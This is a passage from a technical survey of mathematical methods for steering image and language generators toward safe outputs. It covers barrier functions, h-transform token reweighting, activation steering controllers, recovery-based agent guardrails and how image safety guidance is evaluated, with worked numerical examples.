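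This second remedy is already a tightening tube. *SafeDiffuser* also draws the next state before correcting it, so the noise is known when the correction is made. Gadginmath and colleagues mainly add an explicit role for the noise in the proof, an analysis of distribution shift and tests on images.

In a maze, the three versions of *SafeDiffuser* removed all violations larger than rounding error. The planning score fell from 1.02 to 0.76–0.81, though with standard deviations of 0.7 to 0.8. On a simulated robot arm, the reward rose from 0.65 to 0.93. Xiao and colleagues think this may be because staying within the joint limits prevented collisions.

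Only the finished sample has to be safe, and Li, Alim and Azizan (2025), in *HardFlow*, therefore leave intermediate states unconstrained. For a deterministic flow model, each step

1. computes the base model's next state and the finished sample it predicts from there,
2. finds a safe point close to that prediction, trading distance against any other cost, and
3. mixes this point with the predicted starting noise to return to the current noise level.

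At the last step, the predicted sample is the state itself, so the output is safe if the solver finds a safe point. Inaccurate predictions at earlier steps affect quality but not safety. The table gives the share of trials or images that met the constraint.

| Task | Base model | Best other method | HardFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm among obstacles | 6% | 76% | 100% |
| Maze with new obstacles | 2% | 88% | 100% |
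| Bounded solution of a fluid equation | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Face edits within a similarity limit | | 93.9% | 100% |

The table contains no direct test of *SafeDiffuser*. Li and colleagues group it with methods that relax the constraint early, but their baseline for that group uses a different algorithm.

*HardFlow* solves its program only in the second half of sampling in the robot, maze and fluid tasks, because early predictions are unreliable. By contrast, the tube method's main claimed advantage is early correction. For robot arms, *D-SafeMPC* (Sayar, Daş and colleagues, 2026) combines barrier functions that guide the sampler with a predictive controller that refines the trajectory at every denoising step.

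### Is the disturbance minimal?

Gadginmath and colleagues argue that the smallest correction at each step also does the least damage to the distribution, because it minimises that step's term in the bound

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{outputs})\le\mathbb{E}\sum\tfrac12\|u\|^2\Delta.$$

This bound holds if the controller chooses $u$ before the noise draw, but fails if it chooses $u$ afterwards. The proof fixes the noise but still treats the next state as Gaussian, although nothing random is left. For example, suppose the safe set is the half-line $x\ge0$, with $\phi(x)=x$ and no margin. A run that starts below zero and needs a correction at every step ends at exactly zero. Such runs have positive probability, while the base distribution gives any single point probability zero. The KL divergence of the outputs is therefore infinite, although the right side of the bound is finite.

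Reading the squared corrections as a penalty for moving samples makes more sense, and Gadginmath and colleagues read them this way for deterministic samplers. Moving unsafe samples to nearby safe points does not produce the conditional distribution that the h-transform gives.

A safe interval on a line shows the difference. Let the base distribution be $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$, the safe set $[-1,1]$ and $\phi(x)=1-|x|$. With the mixture $a_t=t$, $c_t=1-t$, the deterministic sampler first shrinks each starting noise value, then returns it to its original value at time 1, so the tube's effect is easy to calculate in continuous time. The table uses $\alpha=0.5$ and no margin.

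| Distance of output from 0 | Base | Conditioned on safety | Tube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | 26.1% | 38.2% | 26.1% |
| 0.33 to 0.77 | 29.7% | 43.5% | 42.2% |
| 0.77 to 1 | 12.5% | 18.3% | 31.7% |
| Above 1 | 31.7% | 0% | 0% |

Both methods keep every sample safe, but the tube puts all the samples that would have been unsafe into the strips next to the boundary. If distance from zero measured how close a picture comes to being unacceptable, nearly a third of the tube's pictures would be borderline, compared with 18% under conditioning.

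The tube also moves 42% of all samples even though they would have ended safe without it. For example, a sample that would have ended at 0.90 ends at 0.71, because the barrier condition limits how fast any sample may approach the edge. A larger $\alpha$ moves fewer of these samples, but as $\alpha$ grows without bound, 15.9% of all outputs end exactly on each end of the interval.

Making the smallest correction at each step also does not minimize the total correction. For a sample starting at 2, the tube method does nothing for the first third of sampling and then pushes hard against a base drift that has turned outward. Half the integral of the squared push is 0.73, with 97% of it accumulated in the second half of sampling. The minimum needed to reach the safe set is $1/\pi\approx0.32$, which requires a nearly even push from the start. The greedy rule cannot plan this because it checks only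 whether the next step stays in the tube.

Gadginmath and colleagues tested when control matters by switching it off partway through sampling, using one starting noise and the window constraint. Removing control for the last 5% of sampling left the result looking the same. Removing it for the last 30% made the fine bars across the glass disappear, and removing it for the last 60% left little more than a dark frame. In this test, early correction set the coarse layout, but meeting the pixel-level constraint also required control late in sampling, when changes to the drift carry the largest penalty relative to the noise.

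*HardFlow* is greedy as well, since it chooses the control at each step as if none would follow. Li and colleagues bound the resulting loss relative to the best plan for the whole run. The bound has one part for errors in the predicted sample and another for ignoring later control. It stays finite as the steps get shorter, but does not shrink to zero.

### When the program has no good solution

With a single constraint, a correction exists wherever the gradient of $\phi$ is non-zero, but it may be very large. Suppose the *outside* of the unit disc is safe, with $\phi(x)=\|x\|^2-1$. At a distance of 0.01 from the centre, the gradient has length 0.02, so making up a shortfall of 0.1 requires a correction of length 5. At the centre, the gradient is zero and gives no direction for a correction.

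When constraints contradict each other, the program has no solution. The window experiment avoided this because each pixel's barrier involved only that pixel's three colour values, so the program split into thousands of small independent ones. The same constraint failed on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which generates a compressed code that a decoder turns into an image. A distinct patch appeared in the right place, but it was blurred and had the wrong colours. Gadginmath and colleagues attribute the failure to the decoder not being invertible. That alone cannot explain it, because a code whose decoded image satisfies the barrier gives a safe image by definition. More likely, the linear approximation through the decoder is poor, and there may be no code that meets all the pixel constraints at once, since the image has 48 pixel values for every value in the code.

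Barriers must also be differentiable. If an output may satisfy either of two constraints, its natural barrier is $\max(\phi_A,\phi_B)$, whose gradient jumps where the two are equal. Gadginmath and colleagues smooth it to

$$\frac1k\log\big(e^{k\phi_A}+e^{k\phi_B}\big),$$

and used this to require one of two windows. Different starting noises led to different windows, and every image matched one of them within the tolerance. The smoothed function can exceed the true maximum by up to $(\log2)/k$, however, so on its own it certifies a slightly larger set. Subtracting that amount restores the strict guarantee. A yes/no filter cannot serve as a barrier at all. Text needs a different construction, which the next section takes up, because tokens do not vary continuously.

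### What the guarantee covers

A developer has to use a learned score to judge whether a picture is degrading or a text helps someone build a weapon, because these properties have no exact formula, unlike a path's curvature or a pixel's colour. Gadginmath and colleagues tried this with classifiers and with CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a text. In several cases, unsafe samples scored high, so they met the barrier condition and the filter did not correct them.

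The face edits show that it is possible to enforce a constraint on a learned score. All the *HardFlow* edits stayed below an upper limit on LPIPS, a neural network's measure of how different two images look. The guarantee applies only to the LPIPS score, so it protects a person's identity only as far as the score tracks it. Likewise, if a safety classifier scores a harmful image as harmless, that image is inside the certified set, and a better solver or smaller step will not remove it.

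For content constraints, rejection sampling is a much simpler way to ensure that every output passes the classifier. It also preserves the conditional distribution, works with a yes/no filter and needs no linear approximation. Barriers have the advantage when acceptable outputs are so rare that redrawing is impractical. The bedroom model, for example, would almost never produce the required window by chance. A barrier can force it to, but may push the sample into a state from which the network hasn't learned to produce a good output.

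## Steering language models through token choice and activations

Barrier functions require a state that varies continuously, but language models generate tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A developer can steer a model by changing the probabilities of the next token, or by changing its activations, the internal vectors from which the network computes those probabilities. The h-transform applies exactly to token choice. Activation steering is also a control problem, but its objective usually penalizes the size of the intervention rather than the KL divergence between outputs.

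### The exact rule for the next token

An autoregressive language model writes from left to right, drawing each token $v$ with a probability $p(v\mid y)$ that depends on the text so far, $y$. Let $h(y)$ be the probability that the unsteered model will complete $y$ into an acceptable text. Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, use Bayes' rule to derive the next-token distribution of the model conditioned on success:

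$$p^*(v\mid y)=p(v\mid y)\,\frac{h(yv)}{h(y)}.$$

The rule multiplies each token's probability by the probability of success after the token divided by the probability of success before it. This is the Doob h-transform with one token per step. For a soft reward, $h(y)$ becomes the expected value of $e^{\beta r}$ over completions of $y$.

Much of the diffusion theory carries over, some of it in a simpler form. The ratios cancel when multiplied along the text, so finished texts follow the tilted distribution. There is no starting noise, so there is no initial value function bias. The rule needs only the values of $h$, not its gradient, and it is exact at every step, while adding a drift is exact only for very short steps. A finished sequence of tokens contains the whole path that led to it, so the path KL equals the output KL. The sum of the KL divergences between the steered and unsteered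 next-token distributions, averaged over steered texts, therefore equals the output KL from the base model rather than just giving an upper bound on it.

### What masking gets wrong

Developers who need output in a fixed format, such as a database query, usually use masking. Before the model samples each token, a program sets to zero the probability of every token that would make a valid text impossible, then rescales the rest. Every finished text is therefore valid, but the mask doesn't account for how likely each remaining token is to lead to a valid text.

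In Alpay and Senturk's example, the only valid texts are "a" and "ba". The model starts with "a" 60% of the time and "b" 40% of the time. After an initial "a", it stops 10% of the time and otherwise writes another "a". After "b", it writes "a" only 1% of the time, and when it does, it then stops.

| First token | Base model | Chance of a valid ending | Masking | True conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
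| a | 60% | 10% | 60% | 93.75% |
| b | 40% | 1% | 40% | 6.25% |

Both first tokens can lead to a valid text, so the mask does not change their probabilities. After "b", it forces a continuation that the model generates with probability 0.01. The exact rule instead weights each first token by the probability that the model will go on to complete a valid text. The overall success probability is $0.6\times0.1+0.4\times0.01=0.064$, so the probability of "b" becomes $0.4\times0.01/0.064=0.0625$.

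Masking matches the exact rule at a given step only if every allowed token has the same success probability. Alpay and Senturk prove that otherwise the KL divergence of the masked distribution from the exact one is at most the log of the ratio between the largest and smallest success probabilities among these tokens. In the example, this bound is $\log10\approx2.3$ nats, and the actual divergence is 0.47 nats.

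For a safety rule, the distortion could be large. A reply to a dangerous question might begin with "Sure" or "Sorry". Some safe text begins with each word, so a mask does not change their relative odds. The mask acts only later, when the reply is about to become unsafe, and may then force an unnatural continuation.

Reweighting can correct the distortion. Each finished text is weighted by the product, over all steps, of the total probability of the tokens the mask allowed. In the example, the weights are 0.1 for "a" and 0.01 for "ba", which restores the correct odds of 15 to 1. *Twist, Don't Tilt* (Thimmaiah, Marinov and colleagues, 2026) describes particle methods that apply such corrections during generation.

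Two grammars that accept the same strings lead the mask to allow the same tokens, but one can require more computation than the other. Alpay and Senturk compare two grammars that both accept every string over a two-letter alphabet. One takes constant work per token, but with the other, a program that tracks every possible parse needs work per token that grows with the square of the text's length so far.

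### Learned value functions and long texts

For a requirement such as "not toxic", no program can calculate $h$, but a network can learn it. Training works as it does for noisy images, with unfinished texts as inputs and the safety labels of the finished texts as targets. The decoder multiplies each candidate token's probability by the network's estimate $\hat h(yv)$ and rescales. Scoring a whole vocabulary this way takes a lot of computation, so a practical decoder has to limit the positions where it does this. *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses its value model only where the next token is highly uncertain.

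The errors add up over a long text. Take a soft reward, for which $h$ is never zero, and suppose that $\log\hat h$ is off by at most $\varepsilon$ in either direction. An error shared by all candidates cancels when the decoder rescales, but differences between candidates do not. Applying Alpay and Senturk's argument to the ratio $\hat h/h$ limits the KL divergence from the exact rule to $2\varepsilon$ per token. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random quantities, improves this to $\varepsilon^2/2$. Over $T$ tokens,

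$$\mathrm{KL}\le\frac{T\varepsilon^2}{2}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.1$, or errors of about 10%, the limit is 0.005 nats for one token and 2.5 nats for 500. At 2.5 nats, Pinsker's inequality no longer restricts how much the distribution of texts can change. This is a worst case, but training does not prevent errors from accumulating in the same direction.

Under a strict requirement, the network may also give a positive score to a token from which no safe ending is possible. If the decoder chooses such a token with probability 0.1% at each step, about 39% of 500-token texts will violate the requirement. Relative errors also tend to be largest where safe endings are rare. An absolute error of 0.01 is about 1% of a success probability of 0.95, but 59% of a success probability of 0.017.

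### Why exact conditioning is hard

Better training cannot always remove the difficulty. Pachet and Roy (2026) prove in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* that exact conditioning can be intractable even when the only requirement is that the text have a given length.

The proof uses a model that first generates $m$ random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The bits assign true or false to the variables of a logical formula. If the assignment satisfies the formula, the model generates its end marker immediately. If not, it generates one more symbol first. Every next-token probability is easy to compute because checking one assignment against a formula is quick.

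The probability that the text ends at position $m+1$ is the share of assignments that satisfy the formula. Computing it exactly is equivalent to counting the formula's solutions, which is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose answers are quick to check. With 50 variables there are about $10^{15}$ assignments. Sampling is also hard, because a text drawn from the conditioned model would give a solution.

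The same construction shows that finding the most probable text is NP-hard, because a text that encodes a solution has probability $2^{-m}$ and every other text has half that. Pachet and Roy extend the results to lines with an exact number of syllables and to filling a gap before a fixed ending.

Some requirements remain easy to condition on exactly. If the text must have a fixed beginning, the model can start from it. Exact conditioning is also possible if the model has a limited number of internal states and a finite automaton can check the requirement. Such an automaton reads the text token by token and is always in one of finitely many states, such as "no banned phrase so far" or "halfway through a banned phrase". A program can then tabulate $h$ for every combination of model state and automaton state, working backwards from the end of the text.

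This doesn't work for general autoregressive models, because their next-token probabilities can depend on the entire text so far. The automaton's state is then not enough to determine $h$.

Like the hardness results for diffusion, these results describe worst cases. They matter little when a model usually produces safe text and a developer can resample any unsafe output.

### Exact steps in text diffusion

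Masked diffusion language models make part of the calculation easier because, at each step, the network predicts every masked position independently of the others. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) uses this independence to sample exactly from the current predictions, restricted to valid completions.

Checking each position separately would not be enough, because independent draws can clash, as in the earlier "New Francisco" example. Let $g_i(s)$ be the probability that the tokens from position $i$ onward take the automaton from state $s$ to an accepting state. If $p_i(v)$ is the predicted probability of token $v$ at position $i$, and $s'$ is the state after reading $v$, then

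$$g_i(s)=\sum_v p_i(v)\,g_{i+1}(s').$$

The program fills this table from the last position to the first. It then draws tokens with probability $p_i(v)\,g_{i+1}(s')/g_i(s)$, which is the exact token rule with $g$ as the h-function. Recursively splitting the sequence in half and processing the halves in parallel reduces the number of sequential stages from the sequence length to its logarithm, for example from 1,024 to roughly 10.

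Dang and Ermon tested the method on BFCL-Live, a benchmark that requires a model to write correctly formatted calls to software functions. With Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, accuracy rose from 63.9% to 71.5% under greedy decoding. With random sampling it rose from 22.3% to 69.0%, and running time increased by less than 5%. These scores measure correct function calls, not safety. An automaton could restrict an agent to permitted functions or exclude listed phrases, but it cannot recognise harmful meaning in general.

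Each step is exact only for the current predictions, which change after every step. Dang and Ermon call exact sampling from the whole constrained model intractable. Thimmaiah and colleagues show how the steps, taken together, produce errors.

In their example, a valid text consists of any number of a's followed by at least one b. The text has three positions. The last already contains b, and the sampler reveals the middle one next. The network gives a and b equal probability at both masked positions. Half of the completions are valid if the middle token is a, because the first must then also be a, and all of them are valid if it is b. The exact step therefore chooses a with probability $0.5/1.5=1/3$.

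Suppose that once the middle token is a, the network gives a 90% chance of a in the first position. The true probability of success after choosing a is then 0.9, and true conditioning would choose it with probability $0.9/1.9$, or 47%. The first calculation was wrong because it used predictions that changed once the middle token was chosen.

Thimmaiah and colleagues correct this with sequential Monte Carlo. They multiply each particle's weight by the share of completions that are valid under the updated predictions, divided by the share under the old ones. In the example, the factor is $0.9/0.5=1.8$ for a and 1 for b, which turns odds of 1 to 2 into the correct 9 to 10. The sampler needs the updated predictions for its next step anyway, so the weights need no extra network evaluations. Running $K$ particles still takes about $K$ times as many evaluations as running one.

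The weighted particles target the exact conditional distribution over whole sampling paths, so the h-transform and the particle theory also apply here, and using few particles introduces the same kind of error. If the sampler reveals all tokens in one step, the predictions never change, so no correction is needed.

### Feedback control of activations

A language model passes each token's vector, or activation, through dozens of layers, each of which updates it. Activation steering adds a vector $u_k$ to the activation at layer $k$. The activation is the controlled state, and the layer number takes the place of time.

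The layers add no noise, so there is no natural scale for the size of a push. Any push makes the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered internal paths infinite, as with a deterministic diffusion sampler. Methods that balance the benefit of a push against its size therefore usually penalise the squared size of $u_k$. This is a poor measure of drift from the base model, because a small push in a sensitive direction can change the next token far more than a large push in another direction. A developer can still measure the drift of the outputs by running the unsteered network on the steered texts and summing the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered next-token distributions.

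A steering vector is often the difference between average activations on two sets of prompts, such as harmless and toxic ones. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) treats this difference $e_k$ as an error signal. Adding a multiple of it to the activations is proportional control, which typically leaves a lasting error if something keeps pushing the activations away from the target.

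Suppose that each layer passes the error on unchanged and adds another 0.1. A push of half the error settles where the push equals 0.1, which leaves an error of 0.2. A push of 0.8 times the error leaves 0.125. Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) steering uses

$$u_k=K_Pe_k+K_I\sum_{j<k}e_j+K_D(e_k-e_{k-1}).$$

The integral term, with weight $K_I$, accumulates past errors, so it keeps growing while any error remains. In the example it can settle at exactly 0.1, which cancels the disturbance and leaves no error, but the accumulated errors can also carry the activation beyond the target. The derivative term, with weight $K_D$, reduces this overshoot by reacting to how fast the error is changing. Nguyen and colleagues prove stability if the proportional term alone makes the error shrink at every layer and the other two weights are small enough. The integral term can cancel only disturbances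 in directions that a push can reach through the layer.

The toxicity tests used 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that can lead to offensive text. A classifier rated 4.17% of Gemma2-2B's continuations as toxic without steering and 0.51% with PID steering. For Llama3-8B, the rate fell from 5.80% to 0.72%. Proportional control alone, computed layer by layer, lowered the rate to 0.68% for Gemma2-2B and 1.21% for Llama3-8B, so the integral and derivative terms account for a small part of the improvement. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by 1.8 points for Gemma2-2B and 0.8 points for Llama3-8B.

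Measured toxicity in the same experiment was higher with a language model as judge than with the classifier. The judge-rated toxicity rate fell from 13.4% to 2.9% on Gemma2-2B and from 15.0% to 4.4% on Llama3-8B. These are reductions by factors of 4.6 and 3.4, compared with about 8 when measured with the classifier.

### Planning across layers

PID steering computes its vectors in advance from average activations, so it applies the same pushes to every new prompt. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, therefore call it effectively open-loop, meaning it does not respond to the current activation. Their alternative measures the activation at every layer and accounts for how later layers will change the effect of a push.

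The method uses the linear-quadratic regulator, a classical solution for linear systems with quadratic costs. Let $\delta_k$ be the deviation from the target activation and $A_k$ the matrix of slopes that describes how layer $k$ passes on small deviations. The controller minimises

$$\sum_k\big(\delta_k^\top Q_k\delta_k+u_k^\top R_ku_k\big),\qquad \delta_{k+1}=A_k\delta_k+u_k,$$

where $Q_k$ and $R_k$ set the prices of deviations and pushes, and the last layer has only a deviation cost. The solution works backwards from the last layer, like the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation. With a single number instead of a vector, the best push is $u_k=-G_k\delta_k$, where

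$$G_k=\frac{A_kS_{k+1}}{R_k+S_{k+1}},\qquad S_k=Q_k+\frac{A_k^2R_kS_{k+1}}{R_k+S_{k+1}}.$$

$S_k$ is the penalty weight on a deviation at layer $k$, including its later effects. Suppose that each of two layers doubles deviations, pushes have penalty weight 1, and only the final deviation is penalized, also with weight 1. The controller pushes back by 1.33 per unit of deviation at the first layer and by 1 at the second. It pushes harder at the first layer because the second would amplify any deviation that remains.

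For steering, Skifstad and colleagues measure how strongly an activation $z_k$ expresses a feature by projecting it onto a unit vector $v_k$. If $c_k$ is the desired strength, the push is

$$u_k=(c_k-v_k\cdot z_k)\,G_kv_k.$$

It shrinks as the activation approaches the target. The matrices $G_k$ take a lot of computation, so the method calculates them once and reuses them for every prompt. This is reasonable only if a layer's slopes are similar across prompts.

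To test this, Skifstad and colleagues compared 50 slope matrices at each layer of Gemma-2-2B on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. Similarity reached about 0.8 in early and late layers, but in the middle layers even related prompts scored only about 0.5. They also prove a bound on the tracking error. The bound combines the initial deviation with the accumulated errors of the linear approximation. It held in ten test runs, although they estimated its constants from sampled activations rather than calculating the worst case. The bound applies to the strength of the internal feature and does not limit how often the text is toxic.

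The table shows the percentage of toxic continuations on 1,000 prompts, averaged over five runs. "Live PID" is a PID controller that responds to the current activation and has the same target as the linear-quadratic controller. Higher perplexity suggests less natural writing.

| Model | Unsteered | PID steering | Live PID | Linear-quadratic | Perplexity: unsteered, linear-quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
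| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 8.95, 12.26 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.12 | 6.74, 8.35 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26 | 3.52 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 8.30, 9.01 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 3.72 | | 0.28 | 0.22 | 8.61, 8.83 |

The linear-quadratic controller gave the lowest toxicity on all four models, but it raised perplexity by 37% on the smallest model. On the largest, its advantage over live PID was within the variation between runs. Skifstad and colleagues tuned every method partly on the toxicity score itself, so the results may be somewhat better than they would be on a new measure.

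They also steered models toward truthful answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The share of truthful answers rose from 50.6% to 73.2% on Gemma-2-2B and from 57.0% to 86.8% on Qwen-2.5-32B. The steering also made both Qwen models worse at unrelated questions, lowering their MMLU scores by 7 points. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, a competing method called ODESteer lost less than one point on MMLU but produced fewer truthful answers, 75.0% against 80.8% for the linear-quadratic controller.

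As in diffusion control, the controller plans backward and uses feedback on the current state. However, it steers toward a chosen feature strength instead of a tilted distribution, and nothing in its objective preserves the relative probabilities of acceptable texts.

### Choosing which tokens to steer

Both controllers act across the layers while the model computes one token. Eshraghi and colleagues instead apply feedback from one token to the next, and they limit the share of tokens they steer. The steering adjustment has a fixed size, and the controller sets the probability of applying it. That probability rises when the current activation is poorly aligned with the desired behaviour, and rises further if recent tokens were also poorly aligned.

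They prove stability for a linear model in which alignment partly persists from one token to the next and each push adds a fixed amount. The controller's memory fades, so it reduces the lasting error without removing it. That error is inversely proportional to

$$1-a+g(\kappa_P+\kappa_I),$$

where $a$ is the persistence, $g$ the effect of a push, and $\kappa_P$ and $\kappa_I$ the weights on current and recent errors. With $a=0.8$, $g=0.4$ and $\kappa_P=0.5$, raising $\kappa_I$ from 0 to 0.5 cuts the error by a third.

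Eshraghi and colleagues compared several rules for choosing which tokens to steer, using two models and three target behaviours. Their controller and a simpler rule, which steers the least aligned tokens, changed behaviour the most for a given share of steered tokens, and their advantage was largest when that share was small. As with the other activation methods, stability keeps an internal measurement near its target but does not determine the distribution of texts.

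### Barriers with a safety margin

An ordinary barrier function can keep a toxicity score below its threshold but lets it come arbitrarily close. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, add a margin. Let $\phi$ be the threshold minus the toxicity score, and let $\epsilon$ be the smallest distance they want to allow. They define

$$V=\log\frac{\phi}{\phi-\epsilon},$$

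which grows without limit as $\phi$ falls toward $\epsilon$. This is a barrier Lyapunov function. The controller makes $V$ decay toward its value at a chosen safer distance $\phi_c$ whenever the state is closer than that. If the conditions of the proof hold, then at all times

$$\phi(t)\ge\min\big(\phi(0),\,\phi_c\big)>\epsilon.$$

With a threshold of 0.5, a margin of 0.1 and $\phi_c=0.3$, a state that starts at a distance of 0.2 never gets closer than 0.2. Its toxicity score therefore never exceeds 0.3.

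The control acts on the vector of the first token, while the classifier reads that of the last. A push therefore changes the acceleration of the score and not its speed, and the controller has to react before the state reaches the margin. The guarantee needs several conditions:

- The transformer follows a continuous-time equation, with depth as time.
- The classifier is smooth, and its slope is non-zero throughout the region that the state visits.
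- The first token can influence the last in every direction that matters.
- The state starts outside the margin and is not approaching it too fast.
- The controller updates continuously and can push as hard as necessary.

If a developer replaces a non-smooth classifier with a smooth one whose scores differ by at most $\eta$, the guaranteed margin shrinks to $\epsilon-\eta$. The other conditions are harder to satisfy because deployed models have discrete layers and draw tokens at random. Singh and colleagues state that their guarantee does not cover such models.

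Their simulation used a transformer with two tokens, each a point on a circle. Over 150 runs, the median closest distance to the threshold was 0.340 with the new controller and 0.080 with an ordinary barrier. No run crossed the threshold, but 1.3% breached the margin. Singh and colleagues suspect that the finite time steps, which the proof does not cover, caused these breaches. The barrier argument carries over from continuous samplers but, like the barriers for images, does not address closeness to the conditional distribution.

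### Guardrails that preserve a way back

Guardrails for language models usually classify text and block it if it looks harmful. For an agent that acts in the world, refusing can itself cause harm. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second can brake at 8 metres per second squared, so it needs 25 metres to stop. If it is 24 metres from a wall and cannot swerve, it has not crashed yet, but no action will prevent a crash, so a guardrail has to intervene earlier.

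Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, compute from which states an agent can still avoid failure. Let $\ell(s)$ be the distance of the world's state $s$ from failure, such as the distance to an obstacle or the money left above a minimum bank balance. The safety value of the agent's current situation $z$ is

$$V(z)=\max_\pi\min_{t\ge0}\ell(s_t),$$

the smallest distance that the agent will ever reach if it follows the safest policy $\pi$. Situations with $V\ge0$ are recoverable.

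Before the agent acts, a monitor estimates the smallest distance that would occur after the proposed action. If the estimate is positive, the action goes ahead unchanged. Otherwise, a fallback policy substitutes the safest action it can find. Pandya and colleagues train the monitor and the fallback policy together by reinforcement learning, using the outcomes of actions instead of labels on texts. The same guardrail can protect different agents without access to their weights.

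In tests on simulated driving, online shopping and driver assistance, the method detected unsafe actions more accurately than guardrails trained on text labels, with no loss in task performance.

The value function and its backward recursion carry over from optimal control, but the objective differs from that of diffusion steering. It depends on the worst moment in the trajectory rather than the reward at the end. It also has no KL penalty; the guardrail instead preserves the agent's usual behaviour by leaving approved actions unchanged.

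The guarantee holds only if the value function is accurate, and a language model agent has to estimate the state of the world from text. Random outcomes are also a problem because the recursion averages the values of the possible next situations. If an action leads with equal chance to a value of 10 or $-5$, the average is 2.5, so the monitor can approve an action that makes failure unavoidable half the time. An h-function would instead put the action's chance of staying safe at 50% at most.

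## Tests of safety guidance in image generators

Researchers usually test safety steering of text-to-image models by running prompts that tend to produce nudity or violence, counting the unsafe pictures with an automatic detector, and measuring quality separately on harmless captions. By this test, recent methods remove most of the unsafe pictures that the base model would produce. The test does not measure how far the outputs move from the base distribution, which is the quantity that the control problem penalises.

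### Prompts, detectors and quality scores

The most common prompt collection, I2P, has 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. Harder collections, such as Ring-A-Bell, P4D, UnlearnDiff and MMA-Diffusion, consist of prompts that researchers optimised to get past safeguards. In *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates*, Sakurai, Yan and Xu (2026) detected nudity in 9.7% of the pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated from I2P and in 48% to 73% of those it generated from these four collections.

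NudeNet, the usual nudity detector, searches a picture for exposed body parts and gives each detection a probability. Another classifier, Q16, covers inappropriate content more broadly. *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* (Jeon, Oh and colleagues, 2025) counts a picture as inappropriate if either classifier flags it.

To test quality, most studies generate pictures from the captions in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. They report the Fréchet inception distance (FID) between the generated pictures and real photographs, and the CLIP score for how well each picture matches its caption. LPIPS, a neural measure of visual difference, can compare each steered picture with the one the base model makes from the same prompt and starting noise.

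Results are comparable only within the same experiment, because small choices in the set-up change them a lot. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) counts a picture as unsafe if NudeNet's probability of nudity exceeds 0.6. Sakurai and colleagues use a threshold of 0.5 and also count bare feet, bellies and armpits, while Na and colleagues count only four kinds of exposed body part. For the older safeguard SAFREE on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the three papers report unsafe rates on Ring-A-Bell of 28%, 25% and 64% respectively, though Na and colleagues say they used a harder version of the prompt set. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026), which tests a fine-tuning method, counts body parts instead of pictures and finds 646 on I2P for the base model, 18 to 23 for recent competitors and 15 for its own method.

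### Safe Latent Diffusion and SAFREE

Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) (Schramowski et al., 2023) runs the score network an extra time at each step with a text $y^-$ that names unsafe concepts, then subtracts a multiple of $s(x,t\mid y^-)-s(x,t)$ from the guided score. According to *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (2024), SLD subtracts this term only where the predictions for the user's prompt and the unsafe text are aligned.

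The h-transform explains why such a switch makes sense. Let $P$ be the probability that the current noisy picture will end up unsafe. With exact networks, the subtracted difference is $\nabla\log P$. The probability of ending up safe is $1-P$, so the exact guidance term is

$$\nabla\log(1-P)=-\frac{P}{1-P}\,\nabla\log P.$$

The correct multiplier is therefore 0.11 when $P$ is 10% and 9 when $P$ is 90%. A fixed multiplier pushes too hard on samples that are probably harmless and too weakly on those that are probably not. SLD's switch is a rough substitute for the factor $P/(1-P)$. (The subtracted difference also ignores the user's prompt, which affects $P$.)

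SAFREE builds a subspace from the embeddings of unsafe words, filters prompt tokens that come too close to it, and adjusts the network's attention during sampling. The measured closeness to the subspace and the share of filtered tokens stay fixed throughout sampling, so SAFREE can't react if a harmless-looking prompt starts to produce an unsafe picture.

### Safe text-embedding guidance

Na and colleagues steer the text embedding $c$, the vectors that represent the prompt inside the model. At each step in the middle part of sampling, their method predicts the finished picture with Tweedie's formula and scores it with a safety function $g$. If the picture looks too unsafe, the method changes the embedding:

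$$c\leftarrow c+\rho\,\nabla_c\,g\big(\hat x(x,t,c)\big),$$

where $\rho$ sets the size of the change. For nudity, $g$ is minus the sum of NudeNet's confidence scores. For violence, it is minus the CLIP similarity to a short description of violence.

Na and colleagues derive the effect on the noisy picture. To first order in $\rho$, the new embedding adds

$$\nabla_x\big[\rho\,\nabla_c g_t(x,c)\cdot\nabla_c\log p_t(x\mid c)\big]$$

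to the score, where $g_t$ is the expected safety of the finished picture. This looks like $\nabla\log h_t$ with the bracket in place of $\log h_t$. However, a true h-function stays constant on average along unsteered paths, and nothing gives the exponential of the bracket that property. The method is greedy ascent on a safety score, with no penalty for control and no plan for later steps.

It also limits the pushes to those the network produces for some text embedding. This may help keep pictures realistic, but it can rule out the correct distribution. In the paper's two-dimensional example, the prompt sets the mean of a Gaussian with variance 1, and conditioning on safety halves the variance. A fixed change of prompt moves the mean but does not change the variance, so the resulting distribution stays at least 0.31 nats from the target. Updating the embedding for each sample can reduce this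 gap.

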